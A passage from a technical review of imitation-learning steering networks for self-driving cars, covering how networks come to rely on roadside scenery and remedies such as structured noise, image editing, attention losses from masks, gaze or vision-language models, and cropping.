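Pomerleau developed such a remedy for ALVINN after it failed at the bridge. He called guardrails, barriers and passing cars "transitory" features, because they appear briefly and change only part of the image. Each network trained on less than two miles of road, so its training data contained few of them. The lane markings usually stay visible when a guardrail replaces the grass, so he reasoned that one network should be able to handle both scenes. Going from a one-lane road to a two-lane road changes the useful cues themselves, so he trained separate networks for those roads.

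Pomerleau first tried Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to the brightness of every pixel. This was a sensible choice because other researchers had used such noise to cut a network's errors from 17% to 0.5% on a task of sorting waves by frequency. But ALVINN steered worse with noise than without it at every level he tried, especially on images with a guardrail.

The noise hid the lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible. A unit that detects a feature in effect averages over its pixels, and averaging over N pixels divides the noise by √N. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, averaging reduces it to 0.2 for a 25-pixel lane marking and to 0.07 for a 225-pixel patch of grass. The noise therefore made the lane markings less reliable relative to the grass, when the training data needed to do the opposite.

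Real disturbances on a road are whole objects that appear, disappear or change colour. Pomerleau imitated these with what he called structured noise:

1. On three of every four occasions when an image comes up in training, the program alters it. It leaves the image clean on the fourth, so that the network still learns to handle ordinary scenes.
2. The program picks a random starting pixel, with a preference for the upper corners, where irrelevant objects are most likely to appear.
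3. It gathers the connected pixels of similar brightness. If the resulting region is about the size of a typical object, from a few tens of pixels to several hundred, the program usually fills it with a new random brightness. The dark triangle of grass may turn white, or match its surroundings and vanish.
4. If there is no such region, the program usually adds a new one and fills it with a uniform brightness that stands out.

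To shape a new region, the program used the network's own weights. It chose one of the intermediate units at random and included pixel i if

α|wᵢ − wₛ| + (1 − α)dᵢ < T,

where wᵢ and wₛ are the unit's weights for that pixel and the starting pixel, dᵢ is the distance between the two pixels, and T limits the size of the region. The value of α varied between 0.1 and 0.3. ALVINN's units had learned to detect lines that run towards the horizon, so the added regions tended to slant the same way, and one looked much like a car passing on the right. This method also made the noise as disruptive as possible for its size. A region that covered both positive and negative weights would largely cancel itself out, whereas one that followed weights of similar value would have a strong effect on the unit.

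The original network's error had more than doubled on the 32 guardrail images, but the network trained with structured noise did about as well on them as on the full test set. Its weights for the upper corners were small, and it had developed detectors mainly for the line along the left edge of the lane. It gave little weight to the dashed line on the right, which passing cars often hid.

On the highway, the network trained on the changed data drove 21.2 miles without intervention in its best run, versus about 4 miles for the original. It crossed the bridge that had stopped the original network and failed only when the width of the road changed significantly. A best run is a generous measure, so the five-fold improvement is not an average. But the results from the guardrail images, the weights and the bridge agree, which makes this unusually good evidence that changing the training data reduced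 reliance on the background.

Much of the method involved recolouring the grass, which leaves its outline in place. This was probably enough for ALVINN because each of its units began with a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, and a triangle of grass that is sometimes dark and sometimes light pushes that sum up or down at random. A deeper convolutional network could learn to detect the triangle's edge in any colour and still steer by its position. For such a network, the engineer should move or replace the grass as well as recolour it.

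Pomerleau also considered giving rare scenes more influence, either by training only on images where the network's steering differed from the driver's or by penalising large errors more heavily. He saw three drawbacks. Drivers sometimes steer badly, and both methods would make the network copy those mistakes more closely. The vehicle would have to encounter a bridge in training before the network could learn about bridges, whereas structured noise can prepare the network for one it has never seen. Training would also take significantly longer, because the vehicle would have to encounter every kind of misleading feature.

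### Traces that give the answer away

Editing an image can create a new spurious cue. This happened with the shifted images that taught ALVINN to recover from drift. Pomerleau made 14 of them from each recorded image, seven shifted to each side in steps of 0.25 m.

Shifting an image leaves a gap at one side. The first version of the program filled each missing pixel with the value at the nearest visible point on the ground, which smeared the lane markings sideways across the gap. A larger shift left a longer smear and required a larger steering correction, so the length of the smear predicted the correction very well, and the network learned to use it. Real images have no smears, and the network performed poorly when it drove by itself.

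Pomerleau then filled the gap from the nearest visible point along a line parallel to the vehicle's heading. Road edges and painted lines run roughly in that direction, so they now continued into the gap. He trained one network with each method on the same recordings and tested both on 100 other images of a two-lane road. The new method cut the average steering error by 37%, from 3.5 to 2.2 of ALVINN's 30 output units.

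Engineers at comma.ai ran into the same problem about thirty years later. They trained networks in a simulator that let the car drift away from the human driver's path, warped the recorded video to show the view from the new position, and rewarded the network for returning to the path. Because the video was warped only when the car was off the path, a network could return by detecting the amount and direction of the warping, which was much easier than learning where people drive. These networks did well in the simulator, but on the road, where nothing is warped, they steered as if the car were always in the right place and so never corrected a mistake.

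The company's later training system still had to deal with these traces. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) limited the information that passes from the vision part of the network to the driving part to about 700 bits, which leaves little room for the traces. They trained some networks on warped video and others on images from a generative model, and tested both in simulation and on the road. They used the generated images to show the car in new positions, not to change the scenery, so the results provide little evidence about background reliance.

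At NVIDIA, Bojarski and colleagues recognized that a network might steer mainly by the distortions in their shifted images, so they varied the distortions to make them match the car's position less closely. The human drivers' wandering, typically about 20 cm around the centre of the lane, also weakened the match. For example, if the car was 20 cm left of centre when the camera recorded an image, shifting the view 50 cm to the right produces the distortion of a 50 cm shift, but the car appears only 30 cm from the centre. Such precautions still need testing, because versions of PilotNet from 2019 did learn to steer by distortions of this kind.

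Tampuu and colleagues avoided the risk by not using augmentation, partly because of the experiences at NVIDIA and comma.ai. They also expected 500 km of driving to be enough without it. They later concluded that 500 km was too little for good results on similar roads that were not in the training data, and suggested augmentation or more recordings as possible solutions.

Replacing the scenery in training images can also fail if the edits leave visible traces. Suppose every pasted concrete wall has a faint seam around it. A network with several layers could achieve a low loss on the training images by learning to steer by the road edge when it detects a seam and by the grass when it doesn't. A real bridge has no seam, so the network would again rely on grass, which the bridge doesn't have.

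One safeguard is to pass every training image through the same editing program, including those that receive ordinary grass in its usual place. Every image then has a seam, so the seam no longer distinguishes the images with misleading scenery. The engineer can also test the finished network by replacing the grass in some test images with very similar grass in the same position. If the steering changes noticeably, the network is responding to the edit.

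### What ordinary augmentation achieves

Ordinary image augmentation can make a very large difference on new roads, even when it isn't designed to change the scenery. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) trained a network on two hours of driving with a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area. During training, they randomly changed the contrast, brightness and tone of the images, blurred them, added noise, and masked small rectangles. Most training images came from sunny days, while the tests took place under cloud.

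With augmentation, the truck needed an average of 0.67 interventions on a route with 14 junctions. Without it, the truck missed 73% of its turns and needed 39 interventions. The result without augmentation comes from a single run, because the researchers did not want to break the truck, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

They also compared the two kinds of training in the CARLA simulator, with 50 trips in each town.

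| Training | Training town: trips completed | New town: trips completed | Training town: km per infraction | New town: km per infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |
| Without augmentation | 80% | 0% | 4.03 | 0.36 |

In the training town, the network without augmentation completed slightly fewer trips than the one with it, but drove further between infractions, such as collisions or leaving the lane. Augmentation may have reduced precision on familiar roads, as in the two-cue example. In the new town, the network without augmentation completed no trips.

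These results do not show which cue the unaugmented networks had depended on. Most of the changes affected both the road and the roadside, so the networks may have learned the exact colours of the asphalt as easily as those of the buildings. The changes also included Gaussian noise, which had made ALVINN worse. Here the noise was mild and only one of several changes, and the images were 200 by 88 pixels, so it was less likely to hide a lane marking.

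More augmentation is not always better. Du, Guo and Simpson trained NVIDIA's 2016 network on Udacity's driving recordings with three levels of augmentation (*Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, 2019). The minimal level only mirrored images at random and cropped out the sky. The moderate level added rotations of up to 5 degrees, shifts of 25 pixels and small changes in brightness. The heavy level rotated images by up to 30 degrees and added large shadows, shifts and brightness changes.

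| Augmentation | Steering error (root mean square) | What the saliency maps highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.09 | Lane markings |
| Moderate | 0.10 | More of the lane markings, with more noise |
| Heavy | 0.19 | Almost nothing |

With heavy augmentation, the network did little better than one that always steers straight ahead. The two-cue example suggests why. If the grass is useless and the road edge has a noise variance of v, the best weight on the road edge is 1/(1 + v), which is 0.8 at the original variance of 0.25. If rough editing raises the variance to 4, the weight falls to 0.2, and the network turns by 2 degrees when it should turn by 10. The editing has then weakened the link between road and steering as well as the one between scenery and steering. An almost empty saliency map therefore doesn't show that a network has stopped relying on the background in particular, because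 it may have stopped responding to the image altogether.

The study is weaker evidence against moderate augmentation. Du and colleagues trained each network for 32 passes through the data and point out that the moderately augmented version might have performed best with more training. They also measured error on images set aside from the same five recordings used for training, so a network could not score better by ignoring the scenery. An engineer who uses such a test to choose the level of augmentation will tend to choose too little.

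### Changing weather and scenery with generative models

Generative image models can now change the weather, lighting or season in a recorded drive. The most common kind, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image appears. A text prompt describes the scene, and other inputs, such as a map or a depth image, set where objects appear. If the road stays in the same place, engineers can reuse the recorded steering.

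*FrozenDrive* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generates views from several cameras this way. Its inputs include the road layout, boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, a depth map, the car's movement since the last frame and a text prompt. The weights of the underlying image model stay fixed, because further training on driving recordings tends to make the model forget conditions that those recordings lack, such as heavy snow. On nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded city drives, adding the generated scenes to the training data improved the paths that driving models planned, especially at night and in rain. Because these tests used recordings, they don't show whether the models would also drive better.

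Their reason for leaving the image model unchanged matters for background reliance too. A model trained further on ordinary drives may learn that grass lies beside the road, and so add the same misleading verge to every new scene. The depth map can have a similar effect, since it may preserve the shape of trees and walls as well as the road. In a snowy version of ALVINN's highway, the dark triangle would turn white but keep its size, which would still predict the steering. Weather editing is a good way to reduce reliance on colour and brightness, but to reduce reliance on the position of the verge, the engineer has to ask for a different roadside, such as a wall, a row of houses or nothing at all.

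Current image editors are not always reliable at keeping the road in place. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), which introduces an editor for driving scenes, reports that existing editors that follow written instructions struggle both to make the requested change and to preserve the rest of the scene. If an edit moves a lane line by even a few pixels, the recorded steering angle is no longer correct for that image, and the network learns from a wrong answer. A lane-detection program can compare the positions of the lines before and after the edit and discard any image where they have moved.

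*CLAP* (2026) is an example of careful image editing. It turned clear images into rainy ones on 42 stretches of road, and made further versions at dusk. It told the editor to leave the viewpoint, road geometry and lane markings unchanged, and gave all cameras the same weather at any one moment. It used the edited images to test whether its method still worked in unfamiliar conditions, with the recorded path as the correct answer. Reusing the recorded path for training has a further weakness, because people slow down in heavy rain, so the recorded steering may still be right when the recorded speed is not.

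Fewer studies measure actual driving. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) rebuilt 60 recorded scenes in a simulator, generated new drives through them for training, and tested the trained models in 30 other rebuilt scenes. It reports better generalisation and robustness in closed-loop driving. But the new data contained new movements through existing scenes, so the gain may have come from practice in recovering from errors. A fair test of replaced scenery would train two networks on the same drives, one with the original roadsides and one with new ones, and let both drive across a bridge. The closest existing comparison is still between ALVINN's two networks.

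### Collecting routes or editing images

Real recordings have correct steering and no editing traces, but misleading scenery is rare in them. The Tartu team's 500 km of driving took about 15 hours, and if 1% of a collection that size were bridges, it would contain 9 minutes of them. Using each bridge image ten times in training would raise their share to about 9%, but the network might memorise those few bridges. Recording more bridges would be better, but it requires a crew, a car with sensors and a list of places where the usual scenery is missing.

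Generating images from scratch was once a poor alternative. Before training ALVINN on live driving, Pomerleau used artificial road images, and a set of 1,200 took about six hours of computer time. The network trained on these images could follow a wooded path at walking pace, but it struggled with bends sharper than those in the images. He judged that multi-lane and off-road driving would need prohibitively complex image generators.

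Building a modern weather editor is still a large project. *RealWeather* (2026) adapted an existing video model using 8,000 pairs of two-second clips showing matching scenes in clear and bad weather. Training used eight NVIDIA B200 chips and ran for 130,000 steps, followed by 400 more in which the model generated 128 videos at a time and learned from their scores. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025), which presents a general model for restyling video, describes a driving dataset of 65,000 clips from cameras all around the car, with matching LiDAR scans. The dataset contains about 360 hours of driving, 24 times as much as the Tartu recordings.

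Few teams need to build such a model because they can use an existing one. *Cosmos-Transfer1* generates five seconds of video at a time, so restyling half of a 15-hour collection would take 5,400 runs for one camera. That computing is modest compared with months of driving, but someone still has to check the results for lines that have moved.

Replacing the roadside in an image with one from another recording takes even less work. The engineer needs a stock of these roadsides and a mask that separates the road, its markings and other vehicles from everything else. The program that makes the replacements should choose each new roadside at random, regardless of the steering angle, because otherwise the new scenery could predict the steering as well as the old did. Replacing the roadside in about half of the images is a sensible start, and the engineer can increase that share if the network's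 steering still changes when only the roadside changes.

On an unmarked lane between fields, the grass marks the edge of the road, so the program should leave a strip along that edge unchanged and alter only what lies beyond it.

Real drives past bridges, walls and building sites are often most useful in the test set. A network that has learned to detect edited images can pass a test made with the same editor, but it will still fail at a real bridge. For testing, a few dozen such places that don't appear in the training data are more useful than another hundred kilometres of ordinary road.

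## Training the network to attend to chosen regions

Replacing the roadside in the training images makes it a poor guide to steering. An engineer can instead leave the images unchanged and add an attention loss, a penalty that grows as the network's internal attention diverges from a map of the regions thought to matter. The map is used only during training, so when the car drives, the network takes the same camera images and runs just as fast as one trained without the loss.

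### What the penalty adds to the steering loss

The general formula is

L = L_steer + λ · D(M, A).

L_steer is the usual difference between the network's steering and the human's. M is the target map, A is the network's own map of where it attends, and D measures how far apart the two maps are. The weight λ sets how much D counts. When λ is 0, training is ordinary imitation learning. If λ is very large, the network learns to match M even when that makes its steering less accurate.

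In a network with attention layers, A can be the attention weights. In a purely convolutional network, it is usually the strength of the activations at each position in the last convolutional layer. If both maps add up to 1 over the image patches, a common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(M, A) = Σⱼ Mⱼ ln(Mⱼ/Aⱼ),

which is 0 only when the maps are identical.

Suppose an image has two patches of road and two of grass, and the target map puts half its weight on each road patch. A network that gives each road patch 10% of its attention and each grass patch 40% has a penalty of ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. Swapping those shares lowers the penalty to ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. Unlike the steering loss, the attention loss pushes the network toward this change even when the training data contain no bridge.

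### Masks of object classes

In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) based their target maps on a list of object classes. The CARLA simulator records which object each pixel belongs to and how far away it is. The researchers marked vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders, up to 20 m away in towns with single-lane roads and 40 m in towns with wider ones. Grass, trees and buildings got a value of zero.

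The network, CIL++, uses four attention layers, each with four sets of weights, to combine images from three cameras. The attention loss averages the last layer's four sets, then averages over all the patches that gather information, which leaves one attention weight per patch. It then uses the KL divergence to compare these weights with the mask, which is shrunk to the same grid.

The smaller collection of recordings contained 14 hours of driving in one town, eight in busy traffic and six on empty streets, in four kinds of weather. The test took place in a second town, in weather that was new to the network. With two hours of busy driving, the network trained without the attention loss completed none of its routes. With four hours it completed 16%, compared with 65% for a network trained with the attention loss. Training on two kinds of weather with the attention loss also gave about the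 same results as training on four without it.

With all 14 hours, the researchers also compared the attention loss with two ways of feeding the mask into the network. Both need a second network to predict the mask while the car drives.

| Use of the mask | Routes completed | Routes completed with noisy masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | Not applicable |
| Extra image channel | 42% | 35% |
| Camera image multiplied by the mask | 66% | 66% |
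| Attention loss | 79% | 71% |

The noisy masks imitated the errors of a program that labels real images, with irregular blotches and damaged outlines around large objects such as cars. According to the poster for the same work, *Guiding Attention in End to End Driving Models* (2025), the networks that took masks as input received noisy ones in both training and testing, while the attention loss used them only in training. The noise deliberately spared thin features such as lane markings. The result is therefore reassuring about ragged car outlines but provides little evidence about masks with missing lane lines, which matter more for steering.

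The larger collection contained 55 hours from several towns, with wider roads and highways. On this collection, the attention loss raised the share of completed routes only from 70% to 73%. The driving score, which also penalizes infractions such as collisions and running red lights, rose from 36 to 58 out of 100. With plenty of data, the network could already complete most routes, and the attention loss mainly reduced its mistakes.

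These gains are large, but the researchers repeated each test with different traffic, which does not show how much results would vary between separately trained copies of the network. Codevilla and colleagues showed in 2019 that this variation can be large. Chance is still unlikely to explain the gains, because they appeared with several amounts of data. The gains do not establish that the network relied less on the background, because the test town differed from the training town in streets, buildings and weather all at once.

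Porres and colleagues also note that CIL++ could drive perfectly while its attention maps remained unreadable. In one scene, the versions trained with and without the attention loss both braked correctly for a pedestrian, but only the version trained with the loss had a map that a person could interpret. An unreadable map is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Training with an attention loss also makes a tidy map weak evidence that the network is sound, because the loss directly penalizes untidy maps. An engineer who uses this method can no longer treat the attention map as an independent check and has to rely on edit tests.

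### Where human drivers look

A list of object classes doesn't distinguish the cars and signs that matter at a given moment from those that don't. Human gaze is more selective, and an eye tracker can record it during driving. In *Visual Attention for Behavioral Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, Pal, Mohandoss and Mitra (2018) multiplied each camera image by a predicted gaze map, which reduced the squared error on simulator recordings from 0.0137 to 0.0115. In *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gaze to guide which of the network's activations were randomly switched off. This reduced steering error by 23.5% and increased the distance between infractions in a simulator by 58.5%.

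Both methods need a gaze map while the car drives, so a second network has to predict one. Saran, Zhang and Short avoided this by adding gaze to the training loss, but they tested the idea on Atari video games.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, did the same for driving. People drove in CARLA while a tracker below the monitor recorded their gaze. The researchers chose the 10 of Bench2Drive's 44 tasks that seemed most likely to cause causal confusion, and recorded 20 drives of each, 71 minutes in all. They discarded any drive in which the person was distracted or had a collision.

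Each recorded gaze point becomes a blurred spot on the target map. The map for each image also includes gaze points from shortly before and after it, with less weight given to those further away in time, because drivers remember what they have just seen and often look at something shortly before it matters. A steady gaze adds up over several images, while quick eye movements almost disappear from the map.

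For the network's own map, the method takes the absolute activations in the last convolutional layer, averages them over all filters, converts the result to shares that add up to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image. The penalty is the average squared difference from the gaze map:

D = (1/P) Σₚ (Aₚ − gₚ)²,

where P is the number of pixels and gₚ is the gaze map's value at pixel p.

The researchers compared the method with ordinary imitation learning and several earlier methods that use gaze. It improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on new routes, more than any other method they tested. The paper's headline figure of 76% more improvement compares the 8.2% gain with the runner-up's gain of about 4.7%, a difference of only a few points. The researchers trained just one network per method for this test.

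The project page for *GABRIL* (2025) shows a car about to turn left. The ordinary network's map highlights traffic lights at the side, while the gaze-trained network's map highlights oncoming cars and the light ahead. The page calls the first map a clear sign of causal confusion, but only an edit test could establish that the network is causally confused.

Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, used gaze without an attention map. They blurred each training image in two ways, once where the driver had looked and once everywhere else. If φ(x) stands for the network's internal features for image x, their penalty is

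max(‖φ(x) − φ(x_other)‖² − ‖φ(x) − φ(x_gaze)‖² + m, 0),

where x_gaze has the gazed-at regions blurred, x_other has the rest blurred, and m is a margin. The penalty disappears once blurring the gazed-at regions changes the features by at least m more than blurring the rest. In effect, this builds an edit test into the training.

### Key objects chosen by a vision-language model

Eye tracking requires equipment and new drives. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, replaced the human with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Their program works through each recorded drive as follows:

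1. The vision-language model looks at 25 evenly spaced images from the drive. It writes a summary of the task, the surroundings and possible risks, and lists the kinds of object that could appear.
2. An object detector searches every image for the objects on the list and draws a box around each.
3. The program links boxes that overlap in consecutive images, so that each object keeps the same identity.
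4. It cuts the drive into stretches during which the same objects stay in view.
5. For the first image of each stretch, the vision-language model sees the summary, the numbered boxes and the expert's action, and picks the objects that mattered for that action. A pedestrian on the road should pass this filter, while one on the pavement should not.
6. The program puts a soft spot at the centre of each chosen object, and adds fainter, wider spots from the four previous images.

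If the vision-language model finds an important object without a box, the detector searches again with a longer list. Most images never go through the vision-language model, which reduces computation.

The penalty also differs from the one used with gaze. It is

D = ‖(1 − g) × ψ²‖,

where g is the target map and ψ are the activations in the last convolutional layer. This punishes activity outside the chosen regions but does not demand any activity inside them.

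Gong and colleagues trained on the same 200 CARLA drives that Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded, but without the gaze data. Their method raised the average driving score from 47.8 with ordinary imitation learning to 62.4 on routes from the training data, and from 12.2 to 30.2 on ten new routes. The relative improvement on new routes is large, but a score of 30 out of 100 still means poor driving.

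Without the spots from previous images in the target map, the scores were only 49.8 and 16.0, barely better than ordinary imitation learning. These spots partly make up for objects that the detector misses in a single image. The benefit levelled off once about 75% of the images had a target map, so leaving a few images without one is probably harmless.

### The icon test

Researchers can test whether an attention loss protects against a false cue by adding one to the images. In what they call the confounded setting, they mark every image with icons that reveal the expert's action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did this only for Atari games, using an icon that showed the previous action. Their gaze loss improved average scores over ordinary imitation learning by 13% without the icons and 27% with them.

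Gong and colleagues ran the test in CARLA. They drew a red circle for braking and arrows for steering along the top of each image. The thickness of the arrows showed how hard the expert had pressed the accelerator a moment earlier. They tested their own method alongside the gaze loss and several other methods on the same routes. One of these other methods was AGIL, a network with one pathway for the full image and another for a copy filtered by predicted gaze.

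| Method | Training routes | Training routes with icons | New routes | New routes with icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation learning | 47.8 | 32.8 | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| Gaze loss | 55.2 | 40.7 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| AGIL | 53.9 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 21.9 |
| Loss with key objects | 62.4 | 44.7 | 30.2 | 26.8 |

The key-object loss has the highest score in every column, but the icons still reduced its scores. The drop on the training routes was 17.7 points, compared with 15.0 for ordinary imitation learning. On new routes both lost 3.4 points, which is a smaller share of the key-object loss's score because that score is higher. The gaze loss did better on new routes, losing almost nothing. Each figure is based on 20 drives, so differences of two or three points may be chance, including the gap between AGIL and the key-object loss on new routes.

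This test is strong because the researchers know exactly what the false cue is, where it appears and how closely it follows the expert's action, and they can run the same route with and without it. With natural scenery, a tester can rarely be sure that the network had one particular cue to learn, or that nothing else changed at the same time.

However, an icon is easier to suppress than a grass verge. It stays in a strip at the top of the image, far from most of the regions that a target map marks, so the penalty acts on it in almost every image. Grass touches the road edge and moves with it. Biswas and colleagues similarly objected that an earlier test on Atari games confined the false cue to one fixed area, whereas false cues in real driving can appear anywhere.

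Relying on the icons is also a different kind of causal confusion from relying on grass, because the icons result from the driver's action, like the brake light on the dashboard. A network that passes the icon test could therefore still swerve at a bridge.

A robot-arm experiment in the same paper comes closer to natural scenery. Gong and colleagues placed irrelevant objects in the background while the arm learned to lift a toy carrot or pull a pot. With these objects present, the arm trained by ordinary imitation learning succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts with the carrot and 0 of 10 with the pot. With the key-object loss, it succeeded in 7 and 6 attempts, respectively. The differences are large enough to be convincing despite the few attempts.

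### People look at things that don't affect steering

Drivers glance at shop windows, adverts and other people, and a network that learns to copy their gaze could learn these distractions too. Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019), in *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*, found that gaze was harder to predict when the car was waiting in traffic, which made up about a third of their recordings. Drivers then looked more often at whatever was visually striking. A simple remedy would be to turn off the attention loss for images in which the car is stationary.

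Biswas and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They took a network already trained to drive in CARLA and trained it further on about 70 minutes of driving by seven people in virtual reality. They also used a program to generate artificial gaze, directed mostly at the car ahead, pedestrians, stop signs, traffic lights and the far end of the road. To measure the network's attention, they blurred parts of the image and recorded how much the output changed. The overlap in the table is the area important to both the network and the human, divided by the area important to either.

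| Further training | Driving score (out of 100) | Overlap with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human drives, gaze penalty only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human drives, driving loss and gaze penalty | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Human and automatic drives, driving loss only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Human and automatic drives, both losses | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Automatic drives with artificial gaze, both losses | 10.76 | 0.13 |

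The network that matched human gaze best could hardly drive. The gaze penalty is not the only cause, because that network had no driving loss to preserve what it had learned earlier. The fairest comparison is between the two networks trained on human and automatic drives, where the gaze penalty raised the score by 1.8 points. The network with artificial gaze drove best, although its overlap with human gaze was no higher than at the start. Its training drives came from an automatic expert, which may also have helped. Even so, similarity to human gaze is a poor target in itself.

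Evidence from robot arms is more favorable to using human gaze. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 20 people operating a robot and used a KL penalty like that of Porres and colleagues. Average success on 18 real tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. Real gaze worked better than generic rules about where to attend, and it worked best as a soft influence on training. But a person guiding a robot arm has to look at the object they are about to grasp, while a driver can keep in lane without looking at the lane markings.

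### The target map may leave out a useful cue

A driver watching the far end of the road can follow its edges with peripheral vision, so gaze maps may leave out cues that determine steering. Biswas and colleagues say that their method does not account for this. A list of object classes can also omit objects that affect steering, such as temporary traffic cones.

The cost of attending to a missing cue is easy to calculate for the KL penalty. If a network puts a share s of its attention outside the target map and spreads the rest exactly as the map asks, then

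D = −ln(1 − s).

If a forgotten cue gets a tenth of the attention (s = 0.1), the penalty is 0.105 before weighting and 1.05 with the weight of 10 that Porres and colleagues chose. Steering in their network runs from −1 to 1, so the largest possible error is 2. With its weight of 0.5, that error adds 1 to the loss, which is less than the attention penalty.

Experiments suggest that the danger of hiding something the network needs is smaller in practice, at least with good gaze maps. Makrigiorgos and colleagues darkened everything outside the predicted gaze regions and trained a network on what remained. Its average error on recordings was 0.0168, compared with 0.0153 for a network that saw the full images. When they used the same average gaze map for every image, the error was 0.0385. The predicted maps therefore kept most of what the network needed, and they did this by following the scene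 rather than just keeping the centre of the image. The test was open-loop, so it could have missed the loss of a cue that matters only once the car has drifted.

Vision-language models have limitations too. Gong and colleagues note that their model assesses importance only at the start of each stretch, so it can miss a pedestrian who is already in view and later steps onto the crossing. Their maps also suit objects better than lanes. A soft-edged spot centred on a car covers much of the car, but one centred on the box around a long, slanting road edge may fall on empty asphalt.

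### The background can leak into the permitted regions

An attention loss restricts where the network attends, but convolutional and attention layers mix information from different parts of the image, so the features at the road edge can already include information about the grass beside it.

In the two-cue example, suppose an early layer copies the position of the grass line, g, into the features of the road patch. The last layer then puts all of its attention on the road patch, so the penalty is 0. The network still outputs 0 × r + 1 × g, so it fails to turn on a bridge.

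CIL++ may also have a shorter path from the background to the steering. Transformer layers normally add each patch's own features back in after the attention step, and CIL++ averages all patches before it calculates the steering, so a grass patch could affect the steering even if no other patch attended to it. The key-object penalty has a different loophole, because it depends on the absolute size of the activations. If all the activations shrink to a tenth of their size and the next layer's weights grow tenfold, the steering stays the same but the penalty falls to a hundredth.

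Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that their network would be unaffected by false cues if the expert's gaze did not depend on those cues and the network's features contained nothing beyond what the gaze map contains. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. People get distracted, and a network needs information about what is in a region, such as whether a light is red, as well as where the region is.

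The icon test partly checks for leakage, since icons at the top of the image can affect the steering only if their information gets past the penalty. The drop of 17.7 points suggests that some information got past. Blurring parts of the input, as Biswas and colleagues did, is a better check because it measures the effect of the pixels, whatever route their information takes. In their experiment, the gaze penalty increased the overlap with human gaze from 0.12 to 0.18 on the mixed drives, so it modestly changed what the network used.

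A natural way to test whether the attention loss reduces reliance on a verge is to change only the roadside and compare two networks trained on the same recordings, one with the loss and one without. If both change their steering by the same amount, the loss has changed the attention map but has not reduced reliance on the verge.

### Choosing a source and a weight

Object classes are the best starting point for choosing the regions a lane-keeping network should attend to, because the engineer can make sure the mask includes lane markings and road borders. Simulators can supply these masks without extra labeling, and a segmentation network can produce them for real images. On an unmarked lane, the mask should include a narrow strip on both sides of the road edge. That strip will include some grass, so the training data should also contain roads with other kinds of verge.

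Gaze is more useful where it is hard to tell which of many road users matters, as at a busy junction. A team without an eye tracker can train a gaze predictor on public recordings. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists DR(eye)VE, with 74 recorded drives, BDD-A, with more than 1,200 videos, and DADA-2000, with 2,000 videos of accidents. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) used predicted gaze to raise success on one set of simulated robot tasks from 85.9% to 95.5%.

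A vision-language model suits large collections in which the important objects vary from scene to scene. But such models often mistake conspicuous objects for causes, and the driving network is then trained on those mistakes. *FocusDrive* (2026), which describes a driving model trained on marked regions, adds a human review after the automatic selection. It would be sensible to review at least a few hundred maps, especially from places where the usual scenery stops.

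The weight λ does not carry over from one method to another, because the penalties have different scales.

| Study | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Porres and colleagues, CARLA | KL divergence from object masks | 10 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, CARLA | Average squared difference from gaze map | 0.0001 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, Atari | Average squared difference from gaze map | 10 |
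| Gong and colleagues, CARLA | Activity outside key objects | 10 |
| Biswas and colleagues, CARLA | Comparison of blurred images | 0.1 |

The same penalty needed weights that differed by a factor of 100,000 between two settings. Porres and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 10 and got the best results at 10, so a higher weight might have worked better.

To choose the penalty's weight, the engineer can first train once without the penalty and calculate the steering loss and the penalty at the end. If the steering loss is 0.02 and the penalty is 1.6, a weight of 0.02/1.6 = 0.0125 makes the two terms equal. The engineer can then try weights from a tenth of this value to a thousand times it, increasing tenfold each time, and extend the range if the best weight lies at either end. The engineer should judge each weight by closed-loop driving and by how much the steering changes when only the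 roadside changes. The match to the target map should not count, since a higher weight will nearly always improve it.

Another useful check is to train one network with each image paired with the target map of a different, randomly chosen image. An attention loss limits what the network can learn, and almost any limit can reduce memorising. If the mismatched maps help as much as the correct ones, the benefit did not come from attending to the right regions.

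## Changing what the network receives and how it is built

An attention loss acts only during training, so the grass is still in every image the network receives on the road. Engineers can also remove the scenery from the input, or redesign the network so that it is less likely to use the scenery. The simplest measure is cropping the image, which takes a line of code. The most invasive measures change a planner's internal features and require retraining it from scratch.

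### Cropping the image

Cropping out everything above the horizon removes the sky, the treetops and the upper floors of buildings. The removed part then can't affect the steering, which is a firmer guarantee than any training penalty gives. The Tartu team cropped its images this way, and the networks in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* receive only a window of 48 by 160 pixels from a larger camera frame. That paper doesn't compare cropped images with full ones, so it doesn't show how much the cropping helps.

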